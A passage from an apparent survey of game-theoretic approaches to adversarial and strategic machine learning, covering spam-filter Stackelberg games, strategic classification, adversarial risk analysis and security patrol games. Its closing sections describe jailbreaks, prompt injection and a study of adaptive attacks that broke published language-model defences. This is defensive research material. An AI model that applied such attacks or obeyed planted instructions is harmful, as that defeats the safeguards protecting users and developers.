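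Perdomo and colleagues show that in strategic classification, the performatively optimal model is the leader's strategy in the Stackelberg equilibrium. In the spam game with λ = 1/8, the optimal weight is 1.33, while the performatively stable weight is 2, the same as in the Nash equilibrium. An appendix to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) equates the optimal model with the Nash equilibrium, which is wrong for this game.

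Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable and optimal models are close when the data change only slightly in response to the model. A company that retrains often may then get most of the leader's advantage without predicting anyone's behaviour, though this becomes less reliable as the response grows stronger.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) distinguishes performative prediction from strategic classification mainly by their assumptions. Performative prediction assumes that the data change smoothly with the model, while strategic classification starts from what people want. Performative prediction also covers traffic forecasts that send too many drivers down the same road. But without people's payoffs, researchers cannot use it to calculate what the students between 60 and 62 lose.

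### The slower side leads

Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order of moves depends on how fast each side adapts. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find their best response to it, so the provider leads. If the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers lead, and a sensible spammer plans for the filter that the provider will train in response. Under their assumptions about how both sides learn, Zrnic and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can reach either the equilibrium in which it leads or the one in which it follows by choosing how often to update.

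A spammer who switches to a better disguise benefits only until the next retraining. If that is two hours away, the spammer has little reason to switch, which partly answers the objection that a spammer can't credibly commit to a message.

They also found that both sides can be better off when the decision-maker follows. In their linear regression example, people can shift their features by up to a distance *B* to raise their predicted outcome. The table shows the case with one feature, *B* = 2, a true weight of 1 and no noise.

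| Who leads | Shift in the feature | Learner's weight | Rise in prediction | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the learner leads, people shift a feature as far as they can however small its positive weight, so the learner gives it a small weight. People shift the feature less when they lead, because a larger shift would make the learner give it less weight.

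This result depends on two features of the model. First, the learner can't add a constant to its predictions. If it could, it would cancel the shift, which is the same for everyone, and predict perfectly whichever side moved first. Second, the model treats the whole population as one player. A single loan applicant has almost no effect on the bank's next model, so each would gain by shifting the full distance even if all applicants would be better off shifting less. Some groups do coordinate, such as the ride-hailing drivers Zrnic and colleagues mention, who log off together until prices surge. A spammer who controls thousands of computers could coordinate them in a similar way.

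In the one-feature spam game, both the provider and the spammer do better when the provider leads, so it is not always true that both sides prefer the learner to follow.

Leading also affects how large a set of models the learner should choose from. Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, show that a larger set never hurts a learner that leads, but can hurt one that follows or plays a Nash equilibrium, because the opponent expects it to use the extra flexibility. Such a learner may do better by restricting itself to simpler models in advance, which is a way of leading.

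### Why the model took hold here

Lending and admissions fit the leader-follower model better than spam filtering does. Applicants are more likely than spammers to see the rule. Hardt and colleagues note that regulations sometimes require it to be public, and they doubt that secret rules would stay secret for long. A university that announces its requirements a year ahead can't easily change them once applications arrive, so its commitment is more credible than that of a spam filter's operator.

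The motive differs too. A worst-case model treats a student who buys test preparation as trying to make the university fail, but the student only wants a place. Researchers who want to know what the student pays also need a model that gives the student payoffs. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes separate lines of research on fairness and on the constructive side of strategic behaviour. The paper's own model replaces perfectly rational applicants with more realistic ones but keeps the Stackelberg equilibrium.

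Mathematical convenience also helped. Vorobeychik notes in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) that strategic classification usually assumes separable or linear costs, while security research usually limits the size of a change. He sees no reason for the difference except a greater emphasis on convenience. Separable costs let Hardt and colleagues solve the problem exactly, whereas it is NP-hard when the cost is an ordinary distance.

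Researchers probably also adopted the leader-follower model because experiments were harder to run. Anyone can attack an image classifier and count its errors, but nobody can run ten lending rules on the same population. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set that records how real people respond to a range of deployed models. Collecting one would be expensive and possibly unethical, and it would cover only the models that someone had tried. Some researchers have used real-world experiments to improve their models of behaviour, but most start from fixed data and simulate the response.

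According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, strategic classification is probably the most common way to simulate it. The most widely used data set contains the credit histories of 250,000 people, and the simulated applicants shift their features by a fixed multiple of the model's weights. Senders with a linear loss respond the same way in the 2011 spam game. So the leader-follower model has become a standard assumption here, without much evidence that real applicants behave as it predicts.

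### Is it the same mathematics as adversarial learning?

Vorobeychik claims that nearly all common versions of strategic classification are mathematically identical to adversarial learning. This is largely true for the follower. An attacker in adversarial learning looks for a change within some limit that makes the classifier give the answer the attacker wants, while a student in strategic classification looks for a change that costs less than 2 and gets the student accepted. The same algorithm could solve both problems.

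The learner's problem can be quite different. Suppose the university in the first example prepares for an adversary who can move any score by 2 points in whichever direction causes an error. With a cut-off of 60, students between 58 and 62 are at risk of a wrong decision, and with a cut-off of 62, students between 60 and 64 are. If scores are spread evenly, the university gains nothing by raising the cut-off, because it expects qualified students to lower their own scores. If it instead expects students to want places, it chooses 62 and makes no errors.

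Vorobeychik anticipates the objection that applicants aren't trying to maximise errors and gives two replies. The first is that maximum error is only a proxy for what real attackers want, but has worked well in practice. This doesn't help the university, which can't find its best cut-off by using that proxy. The second, stronger reply is that adversarial training can use altered examples from any source, so a learner could train on simulated applicants instead of worst-case attacks. But in a general-sum game, a training step that holds those applicants' responses fixed moves the learner towards the stable model, not the leader's best one. Kehrenberg and colleagues likewise equate adversarial training with a form of repeated retraining that takes one small step at a time.

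Vorobeychik describes two questions that make little sense in a purely adversarial setting. The first is how scarcity affects the followers. If the university has only 100 places, one student's faked points can push another student out, so the followers also compete with each other. The second is whether a rule can make honesty everyone's best choice. In many economic settings, if a rule achieves some result despite false reports, a rule that gives nobody a reason to lie can achieve the same result. He cites a proof by Zhang and Conitzer that this is not always true in strategic classification.

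The university example shows why. The university can admit a student at 60.5 without any faking only if it accepts a score of 60.5. But then a student at 59 can reach that score by faking 1.5 points. No rule based on the score can admit exactly the right students without making some of them fake their scores.

Vorobeychik's complaint that strategic classification and adversarial learning barely use each other's methods had some basis in 2023. His example is Levanon and Rosenfeld's 2021 paper on practical methods for strategic classification, which doesn't mention adversarial training. He adds that methods from strategic classification had little effect on adversarial learning. Researchers did know about work across the two fields at the start, though, since Hardt and colleagues discussed both the 2004 spam model and the 2011 game.

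Since then, researchers have made more connections between the two fields, mostly in work on strategic classification. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) cites the 2011 game and work on randomised defences against adversarial examples. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) cites both the simultaneous prediction games and an early paper on adversarial examples. These citations are stronger evidence of awareness than of shared methods, but the methods are also becoming more similar. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) trains a neural network against simulated strategic responses, much as adversarial training uses simulated attacks. In a two-dimensional test, the network learned to keep its boundary farther from the people it should reject, since they would otherwise move across it. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest using standard attacks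 on neural networks as new models of how data respond, and say that researchers have only recently begun to test this.

*Adversaries With Incentives*, by Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), links the leader-follower model to adversarial training most directly. They consider adversarial training too conservative, so they list the goals an opponent might have and train the model against all of them. If the list includes every possible goal, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. A shorter list can improve accuracy. In their experiments, even mild knowledge of the opponent's goals helped, though how much depended on how those goals related to the task.

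## Can a defender know what the adversary wants?

A defender who leads in a general-sum game chooses a filter by predicting the adversary's response. This requires knowing what the adversary gains by getting through, what it loses by each change to the data, and how carefully it weighs the two. Game theorists usually assume common knowledge, meaning that both players know the game and each other's payoffs, know that the other knows them, and so on. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call this assumption doubtful in security because adversaries try to hide information. They also point out that a Stackelberg game requires the leader to know the follower's payoffs, but not the reverse. In spam filtering, however, it is harder for the defender to learn the spammer's payoffs than for the spammer to learn the defender's.

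*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) objects more broadly that adversarial learning is not a board game with well-defined rules, so real attackers may have objectives quite unlike the ones a game assigns to them. Attackers may also have moves that the game leaves out. In 2005, spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. Email providers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added noise to the images to confuse that software. A game in which spammers only add and delete words includes none of these moves, even if its payoffs are accurate.

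### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined how attackers get past a security company's detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to confuse the detector. The tricks were simple, and some pages used several. Of the 100 pages, 25 showed the company's name in an altered style, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping, and 16 left out the company's name.

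Apruzzese and colleagues cannot rule out that some of these attackers calculated their changes, but they think it unlikely when easier methods work. Their sample is also limited to pages that left the detector unsure, so an attack that made it confidently wrong would not appear.

These attackers do respond to detectors, as the leader-follower model assumes, but squared distance is a poor measure of how difficult an attack is for them. Cropping a logo changes many pixels but takes seconds. A calculated perturbation barely changes the image but requires expertise. A game that penalises distance would therefore rank the difficulty of these two attacks in the wrong order. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a related point in a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He wrote that the costly part for criminals is building a tool that produces varied attacks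 with no obvious common mark, rather than the optimisation.

The effort an attack takes also differs between attackers. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page, and the organisers ranked them by how many queries they sent to the detectors.

| Place | Queries | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
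| 1st | 320 | 42 days, two people |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 days, one person |
| 4th | 9,982 | not reported |

The winners took so long partly because they were waiting to see how their rivals did. The fourth team had probably automated its queries, which would have saved a lot of human effort. The winners used the fewest queries but probably spent more working time than most teams, so how efficient their attack was depends on which of the two an attacker wants to limit.

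The attacker's main obstacle may be something other than the classifier. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook has four layers of defence against spam, and only the last checks what a post contains. A spammer must first get past checks for automated behaviour, for fake or stolen accounts, and for unusual activity. The price of a usable account could easily matter more to the spammer than the effort of rewording a message.

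### When the wrong payoffs do harm

The game with two filters shows how a learner with a mistaken belief about payoffs can do worse than it would with a worst-case approach. In that game, the learner committed to the costly-feature filter and earned 3, because the spammer then sent plain messages.

Suppose the spammer in fact uses a tool that disguises every message, because other providers' filters look at words. The costly-feature filter then earns 1. A worst-case learner chooses the filter with the highest minimum payoff, which is the word filter, and earns 2.

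| Learner's commitment | Spammer as assumed | Spammer who always disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Costly-feature filter | 3 | 1 |
| Word filter | 2 | 2 |

An error about the adversary's penalty for altering a message, ρ, can do similar damage. In the one-feature spam game, a learner who believed that ρ was 8 chose a weight of 1.33 and expected a payoff of 0.33. If ρ is really 2, the spammer moves four times as far as the learner expected, and the learner's payoff is −0.33, which is worse than ignoring the feature. A learner who prepares for any ρ of 2 or more chooses a weight of 0.44 and gets a payoff of 0.11 in the worst case and 0.19 if ρ is 8.

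### A probability for each kind of adversary

A learner who doesn't know the adversary's payoffs may still have some idea which are likely. Let *q* be the probability that the spammer always disguises. The costly-feature filter then earns 3 − 2*q* on average and the word filter earns 2, so the costly-feature filter is better when *q* is below one half. The learner can do better by using the word filter for slightly less than half of the messages, chosen at random. This earns almost 3.5 − 2*q*, which beats the word filter alone until *q* reaches three quarters. The learner therefore needs only a rough estimate of *q*, since any estimate between 10% and 60% should lead to the same choice.

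Game theorists call each possible set of payoffs a type, and they call a game with a probability distribution over types a Bayesian game. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) applies Bayesian games to predicting numbers. The learner has a prior distribution over the parameters of the adversary's goal, and the paper gives conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) studies the same kind of game. In *Modeling Adversarial Learning as Nested Stackelberg Games* (Zhou and Kantarcioglu, 2016), the learner moves first. It prepares a classifier for each type of adversary and then finds the best probabilities for mixing these classifiers.

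The usual solution of a Bayesian game, the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, reintroduces a form of common knowledge. Both players must share a prior over types, and each must know that the other shares it. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this unrealistic in security too. The objection is weaker when the learner leads, because a spammer who sees the commitment does not need a prior over the learner's payoffs. The solution then depends only on the learner's beliefs, which can still be wrong.

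### Simulating the spammer's decision

Adversarial risk analysis, a method from decision theory, drops the shared prior. The learner treats the adversary's action as a random event. To estimate the probabilities, it simulates the adversary's decision many times, each time drawing the adversary's payoffs from the learner's own beliefs about them. *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) used this method to rebuild the 2004 spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues.

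Like that filter, theirs adds up the probabilities of the original messages *x* that could lie behind an incoming message *x*′, but it also weights each one by how likely a spammer is to make the change. It blocks the message if the sum

Σ P(spammer changes *x* into *x*′) × P(*x* among spam)

is above a threshold. The threshold rises with how common *x*′ is in legitimate mail and with how much a false alarm costs. Ordinary training data provide everything except the probability that a spammer would make the change, which comes from the simulation.

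Suppose a delivered message is worth 5 to the spammer, a blocked one is worth −5, and adding a certain word would make blocking 5 percentage points less likely. The word is then worth 0.5 to the spammer. If the learner believes that adding a word costs somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value equally likely, the spammer adds it in half of the simulations, so the filter uses a probability of one half. With common knowledge of payoffs, this probability could only be 0 or 1, as it was in the 2004 filter. (The full simulation also varies the spammer's attitude to risk.)

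The spammer's decision also depends on how likely it thinks the filter is to block each version. That estimate depends on what the spammer thinks the learner believes about spammers, which leads to a regress. Naveiro and colleagues stop the regress after one step by assuming that the spammer's estimate is somewhere around the learner's own.

This part of the regress disappears when the spammer can see the learner's commitment. The learner then picks the commitment with the highest average payoff over the simulated responses. A leader in a Bayesian Stackelberg game does the same calculation with its own prior, so the two approaches are nearly the same when the filter is visible.

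The main test used Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, each described by 54 words, of which 1,813 are spam. The simulated spammer could add one word to each spam message and knew how likely the filter was to block the result. Naveiro and colleagues trained on three quarters of the emails, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits.

| Filter and test mail | Classified correctly | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam let through |
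|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, unaltered spam | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes, altered spam | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50% |
| Risk-analysis filter, altered spam | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |

(The published tables give 0.680 as the share of legitimate mail that naive Bayes blocked. That contradicts the accuracies beside it, while 0.068 fits them.)

They also tried an attack that adds up to two words, on three collections.

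| Collection | Correct: naive Bayes | Correct: risk analysis | Spam let through: naive Bayes | Spam let through: risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

These are large improvements, but the learner's beliefs were almost exactly right. The simulated spammer lost 5 from a blocked message, and the learner's distribution for that loss had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

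Another test made the learner's beliefs less accurate by changing the spammer's estimate of how likely the filter was to block a message. When the estimate was close to the value the learner assumed, the risk-analysis filter did about as well as a game-theoretic filter that treated that value as certain. It was more accurate than the game-theoretic filter when the estimate was further off, and its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. But it did worse than the game-theoretic filter when the learner allowed for much more uncertainty than there was. The test does little to answer Biggio and Roli's objection, because the spammer still wanted what the learner thought it wanted and its only move was to add a word.

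The risk-analysis filter raises fewer false alarms, but this improvement has the same weakness as in the 2004 filter, which would let through spam from a spammer who didn't disguise it. The risk-analysis filter was tested only on spam from a spammer who disguises it whenever doing so benefits them.

The method also needs a model of how likely each possible original message is, and the list of originals grows quickly with the number of words a spammer may change. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for larger problems that simulates the attacks during training instead of when each message arrives. This version resembles adversarial training, except that it simulates the attacks using the learner's beliefs about the adversary.

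### Adversaries who make mistakes

Even a learner who knows the adversary's payoffs may be wrong to expect a perfect best response. Quantal response models replace it with a probability for every action. In the usual version, the adversary chooses action *j*, which is worth *Uⱼ* to it, with probability

exp(λ*Uⱼ*) / Σ exp(λ*Uₖ*)

where the sum runs over all its actions. At λ = 0 the adversary picks at random, and as λ grows it comes ever closer to always picking the best action. Better actions are always more likely, and a mistake is most common when it costs little.

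In the two-filter game, the learner uses the word filter with probability *p*. Its best *p* against a spammer who calculates perfectly was just below one half. The table shows the best *p* against spammers who make mistakes.

| λ | Best *p* | Learner's payoff at best *p* | Learner's payoff at *p* = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.77 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.27 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 3.44 | 2.95 |

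At *p* = 0.49 the spammer barely prefers plain messages, so it often disguises them by mistake. The learner does best by committing to a *p* further from one half, which makes disguise a more obvious mistake. It also doesn't need an accurate λ. A learner who assumes λ is 10 when it is actually 2 or 50 earns 2.67 or 3.32, only about 0.1 less than it could have.

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tests quantal response in a game of network defence. The defender decides how likely each machine is to get a decoy, and the attacker picks one machine to attack. On a network of 16 machines, the ordinary Stackelberg solution leaves five machines equally attractive to the attacker. Under the optimistic rule for breaking ties, the defender's payoff is −76.92. A quantal attacker spreads its attacks evenly over the five, and the defender gets about −77.4. Commitments designed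 for a quantal attacker did better than the ordinary solution in all 36 combinations of assumed and true λ, by 0.03 to 0.49 points.

That is an improvement of less than 1%, whereas the paper's abstract reports gains of 46% to 175%. The larger figures come from a separate set of 25 variations on the game, and are hard to reconcile with the main result because the variations include the main game's own reward settings. The gain does depend heavily on the payoffs, which Rahman and colleagues calculated from public severity scores for software flaws. When they used an older version of the scores, nine machines tied, and the Stackelberg commitment earned about −80 instead of the expected −63.

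They also tested a commitment designed for λ = 2 against 18 simulated attackers, some of whom followed quite different rules. It beat the Stackelberg commitment against 12 of them, roughly tied with it against two, and did slightly worse against four. Those four often or always attacked the single most attractive machine, as the Stackelberg solution assumes.

A learner that uses quantal response must estimate λ as well as the payoffs. Rahman and colleagues report that experiments with people in security games typically give values between 0.5 and 2, but these values don't transfer directly to another game, because λ depends on the scale of the payoffs. With λ = 2, an adversary almost never makes a mistake that loses it 10 points, but it chooses nearly at random between options whose payoffs differ by 0.1. A method called MATCH avoids estimating λ by limiting how much the defender can lose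 when the attacker deviates from its best response, without modelling why it deviates. According to Rahman and colleagues, MATCH can beat quantal methods whose parameters are badly wrong.

### Learning the payoffs, and faking them

A provider could also watch how spammers respond instead of guessing what they want. In the two-filter game, it needs to know only the value of *p* at which the spammer switches from plain to disguised messages. It can try *p* = 0.5 for a while, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on what the spammer does, and keep halving the range. After ten trials, it knows the switching point to within 0.001.

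Games with more actions take longer to learn. If the spammer had a third response that it used only when *p* was between 0.30 and 0.31, a learner trying values of *p* at random would need about 100 trials on average to discover it. Each trial has to last until spammers have adapted, and the provider has to run a bad filter in the meantime.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows how a follower can exploit this kind of learning. The follower behaves as if it had different payoffs, and the leader finds the best commitment against those false payoffs. The paper proves that the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, which is the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower can also compute the most profitable false payoffs efficiently.

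In the two-filter game, the learner's maximin payoff is 2, which it gets from the word filter. An honest spammer ends up facing *p* = 0.5, where it earns 0.5 and the learner earns 3.5. If the spammer instead disguises every message while the learner is experimenting, the learner concludes that it always will and installs the word filter. The spammer then earns 1 and the learner 2. The spammer can also earn about 1 with a milder pretence. If it disguises its messages whenever the word filter has more than a tiny chance of being used, the learner installs the costly-feature filter almost all the time. The spammer can then send plain messages, and the learner earns about 3.

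So deception can eliminate the learner's advantage, but it can't push the learner below its worst-case guarantee as long as the spammer keeps up the pretence. The learner who guessed the payoffs had no such protection and got a payoff of 1.

Pretending lowers the spammer's payoff while the learner is still experimenting. At *p* = 0.25, a disguised message earns the spammer 0.25, while a plain one would earn 0.75. One small spammer among thousands would bear this loss alone and share any benefit with all the others, so it has little reason to try. The danger is greater when one large operation sends much of the spam. The follower also has to know the leader's payoffs to choose its own false payoffs well, so the common knowledge objection applies to the deceiver too.

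Biggio and Roli suggest using the same data more modestly, to check whether the attacks a provider observes match the ones its model predicts, and to correct the model when they don't.

### Patrols at an airport

Stackelberg games have had more practical success in scheduling patrols and inspections. An early example is ARMOR, which police at Los Angeles International Airport began using in 2007 to randomise checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its terminals. In the model, as Rahman and colleagues describe it, the attacker sees the defender's probabilities before acting. An attacker can learn these probabilities by watching the airport for weeks, but still won't know where the dogs will be on a given morning.

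ARMOR's designers got the payoffs from the airport police, who knew how busy each terminal was and how much harm an attack there could do. The system could also allow for several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability. The police still had to guess what an attacker would value, but they only had to do so for a short list of buildings, whereas a spam filter's designer would have to estimate how much a spammer would value every possible change to a message.

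The short list also makes the game easy to solve. With eight terminals and three dog teams, there are only 56 ways to place the teams and eight targets to attack. A standard method for a single type of attacker solves an ordinary linear optimisation problem for each target. It finds the patrol probabilities that are best for the defender among those that would make that target the attacker's best choice. The defender then uses the best of the eight solutions. Rahman and colleagues solved their 16-machine game this way in a few seconds. By contrast, a spammer who can add or delete any of the 54 words in Spambase can turn one message into about 18 quadrillion others.

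Later systems relaxed the assumption of perfect rationality. PROTECT, which schedules patrols in American ports, was the first deployed system to use quantal response. But attacks on ports and airports are too rare for defenders to readily check the assumed payoffs against what attackers choose, whereas email providers see enough attacks to do so every day.

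## How do most researchers study attacks without solving a game?

Most researchers who study attacks on machine learning never compute an equilibrium. They take a trained model, search for the inputs that degrade its performance most, and report how often it fails. Some surveys describe game theory as the normal approach in this field, but whether that is accurate depends on how "game" is defined.

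### How rare is game theory?

Rios Insua and colleagues wrote in 2020 that game theory had been the "prevailing paradigm" for modelling conflicts between learning systems and adversaries since the 2004 spam filter. A few years earlier, Dritsoula and colleagues knew of only three sets of studies that used general-sum games for adversarial classification: those by Brückner and his co-authors, by Lisý and colleagues, and by Samusevich. The last two share a model in which the attacker and defender each choose a number between 0 and 1, and the defender catches the attacker if the attacker's number is higher.

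These statements are compatible because they use different definitions of a game. In the loosest sense, a game is any problem in which one side tries to raise a loss that the other tries to lower. The min-max problem behind adversarial training is a game in this sense, and Rios Insua and colleagues include it in their review as a bilevel problem. Since adversarial training is the usual way to make neural networks robust, game theory is widespread by this definition. It is much rarer if the definition requires researchers to compute an equilibrium or show that their method reaches one. It is rarer still if the adversary must have payoffs of its own, as it does in the Stackelberg prediction game.

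Researchers may call a method game-theoretic only in a loose sense, without solving a game. *Beyond Local vs. External* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a way of asking cloud-hosted language models about sensitive matters. One model breaks the question into vaguer ones, another tries to reconstruct the original from them, and the two are trained in turn. The training never computes an equilibrium.

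Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) come closest to a count in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They examined papers that propose defences against small changes to inputs and found that well over fifty followed the same rules, often without stating them. The attacker receives a random example, may change it by up to a fixed amount, and wins if the model gets it wrong. The attacker's only goal is to cause an error, and no permitted change carries a penalty. These papers far outnumber the three sets of general-sum studies, but Gilmer and colleagues chose papers of one kind, so the comparison doesn't estimate what share of the whole field follows these rules.

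Researchers on adversarial examples also seem to have paid little attention to the earlier prediction games. A 2020 paper by Bose and colleagues had "games" in its title, yet the NeurIPS meta-reviewer asked them to discuss how it related to Brückner's Stackelberg and Nash models. One review is weak evidence, but it fits a remark by Gilmer and colleagues that work on small perturbations had mostly developed without close links to older research on machine learning security.

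### Attack, defend, attack again

Most researchers start with a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and Roli set out the options in detail. An attacker may want to get spam through, to make a filter so inaccurate that people turn it off, or to extract private information. It may know everything about the model, only what kind of model it is, or only how the model answers queries. Even in the last case it knows something, such as that an image classifier's inputs are pixels. It may be able to alter training data or only later inputs, within limits such as keeping malware working.

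These choices define an optimisation problem in which the attacker's goal sets the objective, its abilities set the constraints, and its knowledge determines whether it optimises against the real model or a substitute. The researcher solves this problem for one fixed classifier, then repeats it with looser limits and plots how the success rate rises. Biggio and Roli prefer attacks that push the model as far into error as the limit allows. Many papers instead look for the smallest change that causes an error. This measures how sensitive a model is on average, but not how badly it does when every attacker uses the full limit.

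The researcher then proposes a defence and attacks the defended model in the same way. If the defence attracts interest, other groups attack it too.

In the Stackelberg game, this procedure computes the follower's best response to one commitment. It leaves out the leader's problem, which is to choose the best of all possible commitments given the follower's response to each. A researcher who tests several defences and keeps the best one solves a crude version of that problem. In the game with two filters, testing each filter against a spammer who maximises its own payoff identifies the better single filter, but it misses the random mixture that works better than either, unless the researcher tests that too.

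But the usual test doesn't use the spammer's own payoffs. It simulates an attacker who does as much damage as possible and therefore disguises every message, so the researcher recommends the word filter.

As in adversarial training, the result depends on how good the simulated attack is. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers which together showed that 18 published defences were less robust than their designers had reported. They also describe a warning sign called hardness inversion, where a model appears to do better against an attacker with more knowledge or freedom than against one with less. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so the search for the stronger attack must have stopped too early.

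Some of these failures came from confusion about who moves first, which matters even when researchers don't write down a game. Several defences tried to detect altered inputs by their statistical traces. A defender can learn to recognise these traces if the attacker has to fix its method before the detector exists, but an attacker who can study the detector first can change its method to avoid leaving them. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented the cycle in which detectors were published and then broken.

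In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) object that the standard procedure, tailoring an attack to a defence with fixed settings, lets only one side adapt. They study attackers who see only a model's decisions, and defences that watch incoming queries and can reject them or return misleading answers. Both sides adapt by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that work, in a zero-sum game that lasts for many queries. In tests on image classifiers, attackers who adapted in this way got past active defences with fixed settings. A defence that also adapted held out against an existing attack built to evade such defences.

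### Is causing errors a good stand-in for what attackers want?

Vorobeychik calls all the common ways of limiting or penalising an attacker's changes highly stylised. Older security research and computer vision measured changes differently, which he attributes to convention in each area rather than any analysis of threats. He defends the standard attacker, which maximises error, on the grounds that it has worked as a proxy. That makes sense when real attackers choose from the same set of changes as the simulated one, because a worst-case guarantee then covers them whatever their goals are.

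The altered examples in adversarial training can also come from a model that imitates people who try to evade a filter, and Vorobeychik cites his earlier work that did this. A provider with good records of past evasions could train on imitations of them without knowing what spammers earn. But a general-sum leader needs to know how spammers will respond to the new filter, and the records only show how they responded to old ones.

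A shared scoring rule also lets separate research groups compare results. Gilmer and colleagues accept that clear, measurable rules helped the subject grow. They say the researchers who introduced small perturbations as a test meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018 this had not happened, and the best solutions optimised the score directly without protecting against other kinds of attack.

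Their main complaint is that the rules match no known threat. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes too small for a person to notice, and found none. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers don't mind the changes. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Knocking over a stop sign is much easier than subtly altering it to confuse self-driving cars, an attack that papers often mention.

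An attacker may succeed without altering any input. Every classifier makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs, so an attacker with enough attempts can submit ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations raise the error rate on unaltered inputs, which makes this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues tested changes outside the limit on the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within that limit. They changed only background pixels and left the digits readable, and the classifier got every image wrong. When they instead drew a single random line across the image, they needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

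They also reproduce a comparison of three image classifiers in which the best choice depends on the share of inputs that come from attackers. One defended model was better than the undefended one only if that share was at least 7.1%. The other defended model, trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, was more robust than the undefended model but was never the best of the three.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less than how easily attackers can find its errors, repeat them and reuse them against other models. A formula that turns almost any image into an error is more useful to an attacker than a larger number of random mistakes. This is a good reason to study small perturbations, but it doesn't show that a defence against them will stop an attacker who has other options.

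Solving the game more exactly wouldn't answer the complaint, because an equilibrium between a filter and a spammer who can only make small changes doesn't help against a spammer who starts from scratch. The squared distance in the 2011 spam game has the same problem, since it also measures changes from an original message. Gilmer and colleagues do come close to the Stackelberg approach on economics. They suggest that an imperfect malware detector can still be useful if it relies on features that are costly for the attacker to alter, which is also the reason for choosing the costly-feature filter.

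### Old attacks against new defences

The standard rules are harder to apply to language models. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads for another person. Either attacker can write almost any text, so there is no original input to compare it with and no obvious limit to set on it.

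*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against these attacks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them, and none of the 12 proved robust. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario tested, while a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none.

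The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general search methods with little computing power. In a leader-follower game, a fixed list represents an attacker who chose every move before the defence existed. A defence can do well against it by recognising the listed attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider this kind of testing worse than how researchers tested image classifiers ten years earlier. Their examples include work by xAI and by the team behind the Llama models.

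For image classifiers, algorithms that need little computation find better attacks than any person could, so a researcher can estimate the follower's best response with a standard program. For language models, automated attacks are slow and need a lot of computation, and skilled people still routinely find better ones. The standard procedure is meant to solve only the follower's half of the game, and it has trouble doing that for language models.

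The 90% figures don't predict how often real attackers will succeed. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and picked the attack most likely to work. A spammer with a small budget might give up much sooner. The near-zero figures in the original papers were no better as predictions, because they came from attackers who never responded to the defence.

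### Training both sides at once

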